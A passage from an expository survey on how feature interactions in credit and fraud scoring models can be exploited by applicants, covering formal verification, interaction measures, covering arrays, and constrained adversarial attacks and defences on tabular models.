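Several later methods check a finished tree model instead of changing how it learns. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) and *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describe ways to test whether changing a chosen set of features can alter the model's output. The 2026 method handles larger models and looks for examples that resemble real data, which makes it easier to judge whether a weakness matters.

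Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count such weaknesses in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*. The trees divide the inputs into regions, and their program counts the regions from which changing the chosen features can move the score by more than a set amount. They suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1 percent of its input space.

The lender's score has four regions: neither feature, A only, B only, and both. If an applicant can change both features and the threshold is 40 points, the "neither" and "both" regions count as sensitive because their scores are 45 points apart. These two regions are half of the total but contain 82 percent of unqualified applicants. Similarly, limiting sensitive regions to 1 percent of the total could still leave many people able to exploit a model if they were concentrated in that 1 percent.

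Counting is also slow. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, the program finished 1,552 of 3,194 test problems on models with at most 100 trees, about twice as many as the best existing tool.

### Newer methods for neural networks and pair-limited models

For neural networks, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves that checking monotonicity is as hard as certifying that small input changes cannot alter the output. Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, make such checks easier by changing the network's design. They clip the network's internal values to stay between a floor and a ceiling, each set by a much simpler function. A solver then needs to examine only these two functions and the final layer, because if no values between the floor and ceiling can break the rule being checked, the network cannot break it either.

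All the networks reported by Francobaldi and colleagues met their guarantees. In a test on recognising handwritten zeros, accuracy was 99.6 percent without a guarantee, 98.8 percent with a guarantee covering tiny changes to the image, and 95.9 percent with one covering changes ten times as large. A method with only local guarantees in training stayed at 99.6 percent or above.

Francobaldi and colleagues also limited how much a prediction could change when only a person's race changed, using data on reoffending, law school admissions and crime rates. Replacing race with features A and B in the same formula would cap their joint effect. They did not test the formula on features that people manipulate.

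Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, applies global checks to both XGBoost and EBMs. The models predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways, using data from 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand. Under one two-feature rule, a model should not predict sliding at a site that has weak shaking and is more than 2.5 km from a riverbank or similar edge. A lender could write a similar rule that its model should not approve anyone with a recent missed payment and no verified income.

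| Model | Accuracy | Two-feature rule |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | Violated |
| XGBoost, monotonic in three features | 69.3% | Violated |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | Violated |
| EBM, monotonic in shaking only | 70.5% | Violated |
| EBM, monotonic in all four features | 67.2% | Satisfied |

Even the last model broke another of Kumar's rules by predicting that sites with deep groundwater would slide. The loss of about 13 percentage points is also much larger than the losses in Koklev's credit data, so a small loss in one field doesn't guarantee a small loss in another.

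Kumar also shows why ordinary testing may miss a bad combination. A grid of 1.6 billion test cases found no violation of the two-feature rule in the unconstrained XGBoost model, but the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations were confined to a 5-metre range of distance that fell between two grid points. People who can run many trials near a cut-off might still find such a range.

### Raising the cost of false inputs

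Restrictions on the score affect honest and dishonest holders of a feature equally. Verification can separate them by making the feature harder to fake. The lender could ask for the registered business's trading records and require a supervised exam for the certificate. If this raises the cost of each change from 6 to 8, making both changes costs 16, which is more than the applicant gains. People who already run a business and know the course material are still accepted.

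Unqualified applicants who need only one change still profit. To stop them, verification must raise the cost of a single change above 15. The next table compares the defences for 1,000 applicants. It assumes that 200 are qualified and have both features, and that the other 800 have A and B in the same proportions as before.

| Defence | Qualified people refused | Unqualified people accepted |
|---|---|---|
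| None | 0 | 800 |
| Interaction capped at 15 | 200 | 0 |
| Each change costs 8 | 0 | 152 |
| Each change costs more than 15 | 0 | 8 |

Partial verification makes 152 errors here, compared with 200 for the cap. The cap would make fewer errors if fewer than about 16 percent of applicants were qualified. The lender may also care more about one kind of error, since a default usually costs more than a lost customer.

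A lender can deter false inputs without checking every application. Suppose each change still costs 6, but the lender examines a random share p of applications and refuses anyone whose business or certificate it finds to be for show. Someone who buys both gains 15(1 − p) − 12 on average, which is negative once p exceeds 20 percent. Someone who needs only one change gains 15(1 − p) − 6, so the lender must check more than 60 percent of applications to deter them. A penalty of 30 for those who are caught would lower that threshold to 20 percent. These figures assume that the checks make no mistakes, but real checks do, as in the Canadian case about a husband's education assessment.

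Checks can also push manipulation towards inputs that remain unchecked. Loan officers at the European bank, for example, needed documents to add income but not to leave out debts. Checking also doesn't help when an input is true but means less than it used to, as with the mild illnesses that private Medicare plans record.

A designer can choose which features to rely on by looking at how much they cost to fake. Chen and colleagues collected 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum. The average asking price was $1,598 for accounts with names of up to four characters and $298 for those with longer names, and prices rose with the number of followers. They therefore required the spam score never to rise when an account gained followers or had a shorter name. Spammers who wanted to use these features to look legitimate then had to pay for them. These prices came from one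 market and could fall if sellers found a cheaper way to create followers.

### When real risks interact

The main objection to limiting interactions is that many real risks interact. Without Medicare's extra payment for heart failure combined with diabetes, for example, plans would receive too little for people who really have both illnesses.

A simulation in *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) shows how much an additive model can miss. The outcome is 2 sin(πx₁)cos(πx₂) + 0.5x₁² + 0.5x₂² plus noise, where both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. For any fixed value of one feature, the first term averages to zero over the other, so an additive model can capture only the other two terms, which account for about 4 percent of the predictable variation. The example is artificial, but the paper's proposed model has a setting that moves it gradually from strictly additive to fully interacting.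 A designer could use it to see how much accuracy the model loses on real data as interactions are restricted.

A designer can restrict only the combinations that are easy to fake. A lender could cap the combined effect of a registered business and an online certificate without limiting the interaction between verified income and debt. Chen and colleagues' results for links support this approach, since limiting the easily faked features preserved far more accuracy than removing them.

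Another reply is that the measured loss of accuracy depends on whether people have already responded to the model. Koklev, Dimitriadis and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all measured accuracy on records that nobody had altered in response to the new model. On such records, the lender's original score wrongly accepts only the 8 unqualified people who already have both features, while the capped score wrongly refuses 200 qualified people. If all 792 people who could profit from buying the missing features do so, the original score makes 800 errors and the capped score still makes 200. The capped score is more accurate only if more than about 24 percent of those 792 people buy the features.

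## Measuring interactions and finding untested combinations

Someone has to find a combination before a designer can cap it or make it harder to fake. The simplest check is a one-at-a-time test, which changes only one feature of a record. The lender's score, 10A + 10B + 25AB, passes this test when the applicant starts with neither feature, because each change alone adds only 10 points and the cut-off is 40.

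The test would work if it started from an applicant who already has A, because adding B takes that applicant from 10 to 45. When A and B each occur in 10 percent of records, 18 percent of records have exactly one of them, so a reviewer who tests a few dozen records will probably notice the jump. When each occurs in 1 percent, only about 2 percent of records have exactly one. If a combination needs three changes, the test has to start from a record that already has two of them.

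### What each measure averages over

Variance decomposition divides the variation in a score into the part that features explain separately and the part that only their combination explains. If A and B are independent and each occurs with probability p, the lender's score has

variance from separate effects = 2 × (10 + 25p)² × p(1 − p)

variance from the interaction = 25² × p²(1 − p)².

At p = 10 percent these are 28.1 and 5.1, so the interaction explains about 15 percent of the variance. At p = 1 percent they are 2.08 and 0.06, and the share is about 3 percent. The share is at most roughly 18 percent for any value of p.

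Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, apply the same idea to any model that returns a score. Their H-statistic for two features is

H² = Σ(F_AB − F_A − F_B)² / ΣF_AB².

To find F_AB for given values of A and B, an analyst sets both features to those values in every record, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the model's scores. F_A and F_B are the averages when only one feature is set. The analyst then subtracts the overall mean from each of the three averages. The sums in H² run over the records. For the lender's score, H² equals the interaction's share of the variance. A version of H² for three features also subtracts the effects of the pairs.

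The Shapley interaction index comes from game theory and describes a single record. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the formula, due to Grabisch and Roubens, for features i and j out of n:

index = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S) ].

S is a set of other features, |S| is the number of features in it, and v is the model's output when only the listed features keep their real values. The last bracket is the mixed difference, which the weights average over all sets of the same size and then over the sizes. The Shapley index therefore averages over sets of one person's other features, while H averages over the people in the data.

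Averaging over other features can shrink or cancel the measured interaction. If the 25-point bonus for A and B applied only to applicants who also had four other features, the index for someone with all six would be 25/5 = 5. If the pair gained 25 points without some feature C and lost 25 with it, the index for someone with all three would be zero, even though applicants without C could still exploit the pair. Gao and Sun note that such cancellation can also occur in the averaged tables used to calculate H.

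The index depends, too, on what replaces a feature that does not keep its real value. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, say that analysts typically use the feature's average. For the lender's score, the index is then 25 × (A − p) × (B − p), where A and B are 1 or 0:

| Applicant has | Index when p = 10% | Index when p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
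| One feature | −2.25 | −0.25 |
| Both features | 20.25 | 24.50 |

The applicants who could gain most from buying the pair have the smallest index, because it explains their current score, not the one they could get. A reviewer can correct this by defining v(S) as the score after the applicant makes the changes in S, which gives an applicant with neither feature an index of 25. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, a 2024 framework that combines variance decomposition with Shapley interactions, lets analysts choose how much the feature distribution affects the result. The fixed-baseline version is best for studying exploitation, because a manipulator can choose a combination no matter how rare it is.

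### Why averages miss rare pairs

The next table shows how the measures change when A and B become rarer but cost the same to buy:

| | Each in 10% of records | Each in 1% of records |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction variance, in squared points | 5.06 | 0.06 |
| Share of variance (H²) | 15% | 3% |
| Average size of the Shapley index, in points | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mixed difference, in points | 25 | 25 |
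| Profit from buying both features | 3 | 3 |

The exploitable region grows from 99 percent to 99.99 percent of unqualified applicants because fewer of them already have both features.

Gao and Sun recommend ranking pairs by the interaction variance itself, rather than dividing it by the total as H² does. Dividing lowers a pair's rank when its features also have strong separate effects. In their tests on functions with known interactions, the undivided measure placed 88 percent of the true pairs in its top 15, compared with 48 percent for H². This is a good reason to prefer the undivided measure for building a model, but it makes rare pairs harder to see. In the lender's case, the undivided measure falls about 83-fold, while H² falls about fivefold.

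Their method for choosing pairs also drops any interaction whose strength, the square root of its variance, is below 2 percent of the standard deviation of the model's predictions. Suppose the lender's score had many other features and a standard deviation of 20 points, making the minimum 0.4 points. The interaction between A and B has a strength of 2.25 points when each feature occurs in 10 percent of records and 0.25 points when each occurs in 1 percent. The method would keep the pair in the first case and drop it in the second.

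Real interactions can be just as concentrated. In French motor insurance data, Gao and Sun found that new cars of one brand accounted for 64 percent of the interaction variance between a car's age and its brand. The predicted claim rate for these cars was 2.3 times the rate predicted from the separate effects of age and brand. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) reports that interactions made up 42 to 79 percent of the explained effects across six datasets. But in two of the datasets, on incomes and house prices, interactions were active for only 7 to 17 percent of feature-record pairs.

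### The score or the decision

Measuring interactions in the decision gives a different result. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the interaction between A and B explains 82 percent of the variance in decisions when each feature occurs in 10 percent of records, and 98 percent when each occurs in 1 percent. A reviewer who calculated H² for decisions would therefore notice the pair.

The additive score that gives 22.5 points for each feature produces the same decisions and percentages, so this calculation can't show whether the cause is an interaction in the score or only the cut-off. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) warns of a similar problem in medical models that report their output on more than one scale. A reviewer needs the decision scale to see who can get approved and the score's scale to decide what to change in the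 model.

### Interactions that come from noise

Gao and Sun check whether an interaction is real by training a second model on separate data. In the insurance data, the interaction between a car's age and its region was the fourth strongest on average, but the second model never reproduced more than 21 percent of it. Each model had learned its own corrections from the few hundred to few thousand new cars in each region.

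An accidental interaction is useless for prediction, but customers can still exploit it, so a reviewer should measure the model in use and keep accidental interactions on the list. Removing them also sacrifices the least accuracy. On a dataset of 10,459 credit applications, Gao and Sun's method kept an average of two out of 253 feature pairs. Adding the selected pairs to an additive model left its error (log loss) unchanged at 0.551, while adding all 253 raised it to 0.592.

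Correlated features complicate the search for interactions. Gao and Sun simulated an interaction between two features and also gave the model a noisy copy of each. Their method, applied to XGBoost models, nearly always reported the real pair, plus two pairs that included a copy and were about a seventh as strong. These weaker pairs matter too, because a copy might be easier to fake than the original feature.

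### Covering many combinations with few tests

Fifty features form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Software testers face a similar problem, because programs have too many possible settings to try them all, and they often use a covering array. This is a list of tests in which every combination of values of any t inputs appears at least once. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an example with four yes-or-no inputs, where five tests cover all the pairs:

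| Test | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns contain 00, 01, 10 and 11. Trying every combination of all four inputs would take 16 tests.

The saving grows quickly with the number of features. For 50 yes-or-no features, nine tests cover all four combinations of every pair. Every feature is off in the first test, and each is on in a different set of five of the other eight tests. There are 56 such sets, enough for 50 features. Because any two features have different sets of the same size, each is sometimes on while the other is off. Two sets of five out of eight must overlap, so both are sometimes on together.

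The evidence for testing only small combinations comes from ordinary software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two inputs caused most of the failures it studied, and that all or nearly all involved six or fewer. In one web server, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value caused about 40 percent of failures, combinations of two caused another 30 percent, and three or fewer caused almost 90 percent in total. NIST (2016) reported no known failure involving more than six inputs.

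This pattern may not carry over to learned models, because programmers rarely combine many conditions by hand, but a training algorithm may combine many features. Some models limit the size of an interaction. For example, the trees in Gao and Sun's XGBoost models have at most six tests on a path, so the models' scores can't contain an interaction among more than six features. A neural network need not have such a limit. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) uses covering arrays to test vehicles that rely on neural networks. It warns that a fault may depend on a larger combination of inputs than the array covers, and adds other kinds of test.

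Failures in a scoring model are also harder to recognise than crashes in a program, because an approval may be correct. In most tests of a nine-test array, about half the features are on, so if one of those tests ends in approval, the reviewer can't tell which pair of features was responsible.

A designer who has the model can avoid this problem by scoring each combination of changes separately. For one record with 50 yes-or-no features, covering every pair of changes takes 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276 scores, and covering the triples as well brings the total to 20,876. For 10,000 records, that is about 209 million scores. Gao and Sun's software made about 7 million predictions a second on one graphics processor. At that rate, the whole job would take half a minute. If each feature had 12 possible values, the triples alone would take about 13 hours. Covering arrays are more useful when each test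 takes a lot of work, such as a full application with documents, or when the reviewer wants to cover larger combinations.

### Combinations missing from the training data

Coverage can also describe the data that a model learned from. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the proportion of valid combinations of t values that appear in a dataset. Continuous features such as income first have to be split into ranges, and a narrow weakness inside a range can go unnoticed, as in Kumar's earthquake models.

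If three independent traits each occur in 5 percent of people, all three occur together in one person in 8,000. A dataset of 10,000 records would contain about one such person, with a 29 percent chance of containing none. Even if the combination does appear once, that is not enough to count it as covered. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that one training record may have no effect on a model, even though one test can reveal a software fault, and proposes measuring how often each combination occurs. In the paper's pilot study, uneven frequencies sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, adding more data did not always remove the effect, and measures of feature importance did not predict it.

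*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) describes how to search for gaps, which are combinations that fall below a chosen minimum count even though every simpler version meets it. Suppose the minimum is 50 and, in a dataset of 10,000 people, 100 have A, 100 have B, and one has both. The combination of A and B is then a gap. Any larger combination that contains both A and B must be rare too, so reporting only the simplest gaps keeps the list shorter. The list can still grow exponentially with the number of features, so no algorithm can guarantee to find every gap in polynomial time. Some gaps are impossible combinations, which an analyst should remove.

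The model may score a missing combination too high or too low, so the reviewer has to check each score. Filling the gaps with artificial data, as *Chameleon* (2024) does for under-represented groups, would not solve a lender's problem, because nobody knows whether an invented borrower would have repaid.

*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) measures how coverage differs between two datasets. A lender could use this measure to list combinations that appear in recent applications but not in its training data. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) uses coverage to predict where a model will make errors, though it notes that other researchers have criticised earlier uses of coverage in deep learning.

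### Interaction order and adversarial changes

Some researchers have asked whether particular kinds of interaction make models easier to fool. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied image classifiers under adversarial attack, in which an algorithm makes small changes to an image so that the model misclassifies it. They measured the mixed difference for pairs of image regions while keeping m other regions visible and masking the rest. They called m the order of the interaction. Because m counts the other visible regions and not the interacting features, a plain two-feature interaction such as 25AB has the same strength at every order.

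The attacks mainly affected high-order interactions, which are measured with most of the other image regions visible. In one network, interactions measured with fewer than half the other regions visible decreased only a little, while those measured with 95 percent visible fell from 0.01 to −0.059. Training on attacked images made the high-order interactions harder to disrupt. Ren and colleagues attributed this to low-order interactions that had become more specific to one category of image.

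Later findings are mostly consistent with this. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) found that interactions among many inputs were more sensitive to attacks than interactions among few. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) added random noise to inputs and found that the variance of an interaction grew roughly exponentially with the number of inputs in it. Both papers use "order" to mean the number of interacting inputs, so they support a related but slightly different claim.

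The cause of this pattern is less certain than the pattern itself. Ren and colleagues argued that high-order interactions suffer more because they depend on more altered inputs. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) also found high-order interactions less stable under random noise, but the noise was about the same size relative to the signal at every order. A higher ratio of noise to signal therefore can't explain the instability, at least for random changes.

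Deng and colleagues come closer to scoring models, with neural networks trained on two tables of data, Census and Commercial. They trained some networks to avoid high-order interactions and others to avoid low-order ones, then attacked them all. The table shows accuracy under attack for the five-layer networks:

| Network | Census | Commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly low-order interactions | 42.4% | 29.8% |
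| Ordinary training | 38.2% | 27.0% |
| Mainly middle-order interactions | 15.9% | 23.7% |
| Mainly high-order interactions | 7.3% | 22.0% |

Suppressing high-order interactions helped by only three or four percentage points compared with ordinary training. The attacks could alter every feature slightly, however difficult or expensive that would be for a real person, and were designed only to cause errors, not to obtain favourable decisions. They are therefore a poor model of an applicant who buys two certificates. The evidence is also not independent, because Quanshi Zhang is an author of both the 2021 and 2025 papers. Zhang leads a group that had published more than fifteen papers on such interactions by 2023, according to *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023).

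### Methods for larger models

Checking every pair becomes slow when a model has thousands of inputs. Newer methods save time by assuming that only a few interactions matter. *SPEX* (2025) masks different sets of words in a language model's input and uses a sparse Fourier transform, which recovers a few strong patterns from a limited number of measurements. According to its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) fits a tree model to imitate the original model, calculates the interactions exactly in the trees, and corrects for some of the difference between the two models. It reports results with thousands of features.

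These methods make the averages faster to compute, but a rare combination can still have almost no effect on them. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies features that a language model forms internally, averages each pair's interaction strength only over cases where it isn't zero. For the lender, a similar average over records with both A and B would be 20 points when the features are common and 24.5 when they are rare. This avoids the dilution if the data contain at least one such record.

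### Ranking combinations by gain and cost

A reviewer can rank combinations by what a manipulator would gain from each, to find the ones people will exploit. Suppose the lender's score also gives 10 points for a verified income, 10 for a long repayment record and 25 more for both. Each of these features occurs in half of applications, and faking either one costs 20. A and B each occur in 1 percent of applications and cost 6 each to fake. Approval is worth 15.

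| Pair | Average strength of the interaction | Cost of faking both | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and repayment record | 6.25 points | 40 | None |
| A and B | 0.25 points | 12 | 3 |

By average strength, the income pair looks 25 times as important. But nobody would fake it, since even one of its features costs more than approval is worth, while almost any rejected applicant could profit from A and B. The following procedure puts A and B at the top:

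1. List the changes that applicants could make without becoming better qualified, and estimate what each costs. Include any saving from making several together, and leave out impossible combinations.
2. Take a sample of rejected applications and add records with combinations that the training data lack. For each record, score every single change, pair and triple on the list.
3. Keep the combinations that lead to approval for less than approval is worth. Leave out any that contain a smaller combination that already works, so that A and B do not reappear with every other feature.
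4. Rank the rest by total profit, adding up (value of approval − cost) over all the rejected applicants who could use each one. Review the largest individual profits separately, in case a combination is very valuable to a few people.
5. For each combination near the top, calculate the mixed difference, count the training records that contain it, and check whether a second model reproduces it.

A lender usually doesn't know which rejected applicants would have repaid, so the total in step 4 includes some people who deserved approval and is best treated as an upper limit. The costs are also estimates, and the survey about Kenyan phone use showed how unreliable such guesses can be. Repeating the ranking with every cost halved would show which combinations could become profitable if faking were cheaper.

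The checks in step 5 help the designer choose a remedy. If the mixed difference is close to zero, removing the interaction won't help, because the points come from the separate features. If the difference is large but a second model doesn't reproduce it, the designer can probably remove the interaction without losing accuracy. If the second model does reproduce it, the combination may reflect a real difference in risk, and verifying the features will harm honest applicants less than taking away their points.

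## Simulating exploitation before release and detecting it afterwards

If the list of possible changes is short, a designer can score every pair and triple of them. If applicants can alter many features by any amount, there are too many combinations to list, and the designer needs a program that searches for changes that reverse the decision. In a constrained attack, the program may alter only features that users control, and the result must be a record that could really exist. After release, some records arrive already manipulated, and someone has to work out which ones.

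### Setting up a constrained attack

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked models trained on four public datasets. Three contain card or online transactions, a few of which are fraudulent, and the fourth contains loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform.

A tester first decides which features users can change. A borrower chooses the amount, purpose and term of a loan and states their own income, but cannot edit a credit bureau's records. The testing program stores these decisions as a mask, a list with a 1 for each feature users can change and a 0 for each they can't, and multiplies every proposed change by the mask.

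The tester also lists the relations that must hold between features. In the Lending Club data, the monthly instalment follows from the amount, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = amount × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1 percent a month costs $332 a month over 36 months and $222 over 60. If a program lowers the instalment to $222 but leaves the term at 36 months, the lender's software could reject the record. A borrower who asks for the longer term changes both features at once, so the simulated attack should too. Other relations are simpler, such as that a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts, or that a card can't be partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

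Finally, the tester limits the changes the program can make. Zeng and colleagues let each numerical feature move by at most 0.1 standard deviations and gave the program ten steps. They call this a stress test, not a complete model of what manipulation requires.

### How the searches keep records valid

CAPGD (constrained adaptive projected gradient descent) uses the model's gradient, which shows how a small change in each feature would affect the output. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, describe how it works. Each relation has a penalty that is zero when the relation holds and grows as the record departs from it. At every step, the program:

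1. moves the features in the direction that makes the model more wrong while keeping the penalties low;
2. pulls back any feature that has gone over the budget;
3. repairs the record, for example by recalculating the instalment.

MOEVA is an evolutionary search that keeps a population of altered records, varies them and selects the best for the next round. It judges each record by how close the model is to making a mistake on it, how little it has changed, and how nearly it satisfies the relations. MOEVA needs only the model's scores, so it also works on decision trees, which have no useful gradient. A combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first because it is faster, then uses MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed.

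Some relations are too complicated to repair with a formula. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) alternates attack steps with steps of a diffusion model that gradually move an invalid record towards a valid one.

The choice of search method matters when features interact. Suppose that A and B in the earlier table of scores can take any value from 0 to 1, so that the interacting score is 100 − 30A + 20B + 40AB. A gradient search that starts with both at 0 raises B and leaves A alone. Raising A increases the score only once B is above 0.75, so a search with a budget of 0.1 never finds the gain from raising both. If each change alone lowered the score, the gradient search would not start. An evolutionary search can try both changes at once, though it may need luck to find the right pair when there are many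 features.

### Why invalid records mislead

Some testers ignore the relations during the attack and throw away the invalid records afterwards. Zeng and colleagues compared this with an attack that respected the mask and enforced key relations at every step. They measured performance by PR-AUC, which shows how well a model ranks rare cases such as fraud above ordinary ones, with 1 as a perfect score. They also counted valid reversals, meaning altered records that changed the prediction and broke no rule. These are the results for a small neural network, averaged over three runs:

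| Dataset | PR-AUC, no attack | PR-AUC, relations ignored | Valid reversals | PR-AUC, relations and mask enforced | Valid reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.105 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (online fraud) | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.412 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov (simulated card fraud) | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.501 | 13.0 |

On Sparkov, an attack that ignored the relations between features made the model look worthless but produced no record that a fraudster could submit. On Lending Club, a tester who filtered out invalid records after the search would have found about four valid reversals and might have declared the model safe. With the same budget, a program that kept the records valid as it searched found more than 2,800.

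The mask had opposite effects on the two real datasets. On IEEE-CIS, with the relations enforced, adding the mask cut the number of valid reversals from 93.7 to 4.3, because the model relied mostly on features that fraudsters can't change. On Lending Club, adding the mask raised the number from 2,071 to 2,832, while the total number of reversals, valid or not, stayed at about 2,830. The mask probably helped there by stopping the program from altering features whose relations it didn't repair.

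These counts include all changed predictions, some of which may have made good borrowers look bad. No applicant would want that, so a lender should count only changes from refusal to approval.

Filtering can also change which model looks best. In another test on IEEE-CIS, using a gradient-free attack, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC of three models before filtering and the lowest afterwards.

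### Attacks on loan models

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans and four attacks that could change only six features: income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance, credit utilization, loan purpose and postcode. FGSM takes one step along the gradient, PGD takes many, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Salt-and-pepper noise sets some features to their lowest or highest value without trying to improve the score.

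The table shows the percentage of defaulters that each model caught after ordinary training:

| Model | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.8 | 65.0 | 56.2 |
| Neural network | 77.3 | 69.8 | 75.1 |
| Transformer | 75.9 | 65.6 | 50.5 |

Logistic regression has no interactions on the log-odds scale, yet it was more vulnerable than the neural network to both attacks. The transformer, which can learn interactions, did worst against DeepFool. So these attacks can work without interactions, and the study provides no clear evidence that interactions make a model easier to exploit.

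A common defence is adversarial training, in which the designer adds attacked records with their correct labels to the training data. Niewzwaag and colleagues mixed 20 percent attacked records with 80 percent ordinary ones, then tested each model against every attack. These are the AUC values for the transformer:

| Training data | No attack | PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
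| Ordinary | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| With DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| With noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| With all attacks | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

The model trained with PGD scored higher under attack than without one, which is suspicious. The share of good borrowers classified correctly was the same with and without PGD, which suggests that the attack altered only defaulters' records. PGD shifts features by a fixed amount, so the model can learn to recognise the shift as a sign of default, as Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge. Real applicants would not all change their features by the same amount, so the score of 0.976 probably overstates the protection. The improvement from training with DeepFool, from 0.856 to 0.907 against the same attack, is more believable because DeepFool makes the smallest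 change it can.

Training on the gradient-based attacks gave almost no protection against noise. Training on all the attacks gave the most balanced result. The same pattern appeared in a smaller dataset of Prosper loans.

Zeng and colleagues also found adversarial training useful. Under the attack that enforced the relations and the mask, it raised PR-AUC from 0.105 to 0.316 on Lending Club and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. A simpler defence, which limited values to within three standard deviations of the average, did not help on Lending Club and made Sparkov worse. This is unsurprising because the attack moved each feature by at most a tenth of a standard deviation.

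### Attacks on tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models first learn from many artificial tables. To make predictions for a lender, they then use past loans with known outcomes as context, without further training. Djilani and colleagues tested two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with a budget of 0.5, ten steps of CAPGD and 100 rounds of MOEVA. The Lending Club dataset had 28 features and nine relations, and a dataset of phishing links had 63 features and 14 relations.

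They attacked records from one class in each dataset. The table shows the percentage of these that the models still classified correctly, with STG, a neural network for tables, and XGBoost for comparison:

| Model | Loans: no attack | CAPGD | CAA | Links: no attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0 | 56.1 | 52.6 | 93.3 | 71.5 | 56.9 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | n/a | 10.3 | 97.4 | n/a | 16.3 |
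| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |

A failed attack shows only that a particular search found nothing in the time it was given. On the links, TabICL's accuracy was 82.9 percent under CAPGD alone and 20.2 percent once the evolutionary search was added, so a tester who ran only CAPGD would have concluded that the model was fairly safe. Raising the number of MOEVA rounds from 50 to 200 more than halved the accuracy of both foundation models on the links.

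Attackers may not need access to the lender's model. Altered loan records that another neural network, VIME, misclassified also reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9 percent and TabICL's to 8.8 percent, about as low as direct attacks did. But attacks worked better when the attacker knew the data. Accuracy on loans fell to 9.2 percent when the attacker used a copy of TabPFNv2 with the lender's exact context, to 32.6 percent with a different sample from the same data, and to 46.0 percent with only a tenth of the context.

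Djilani and colleagues developed a defence that replaces examples in the context with attacked versions and leaves the model unchanged. Against the CAA attack, it raised TabPFNv2's accuracy on loans from 9.0 to 41.2 percent. Retraining the model's weights raised it to 12.0 percent. But when they built the defence with the CAPGD attack alone, accuracy against CAA was only 14.7 percent. Some conventional models did better after adversarial training, with one reaching 69.9 percent. Another, however, no longer recognised any records of the attacked class, even without an attack.

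### What most studies leave out

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies that proposed new attacks on tabular models. The table shows how many considered each question:

| Question | Studies |
|---|---|
| How often does the attack succeed? | 53 |
| Is the altered record valid in any respect? | 44 |
| Does the attack leave alone features that users can't change? | 33 |
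| Do relations between features still hold? | 28 |
| Does the attack work on a defended model? | 19 |
| Does it also work on other models? | 15 |
| Would the record look believable to an expert? | 11 |
| Does the person's correct classification stay the same? | 6 |

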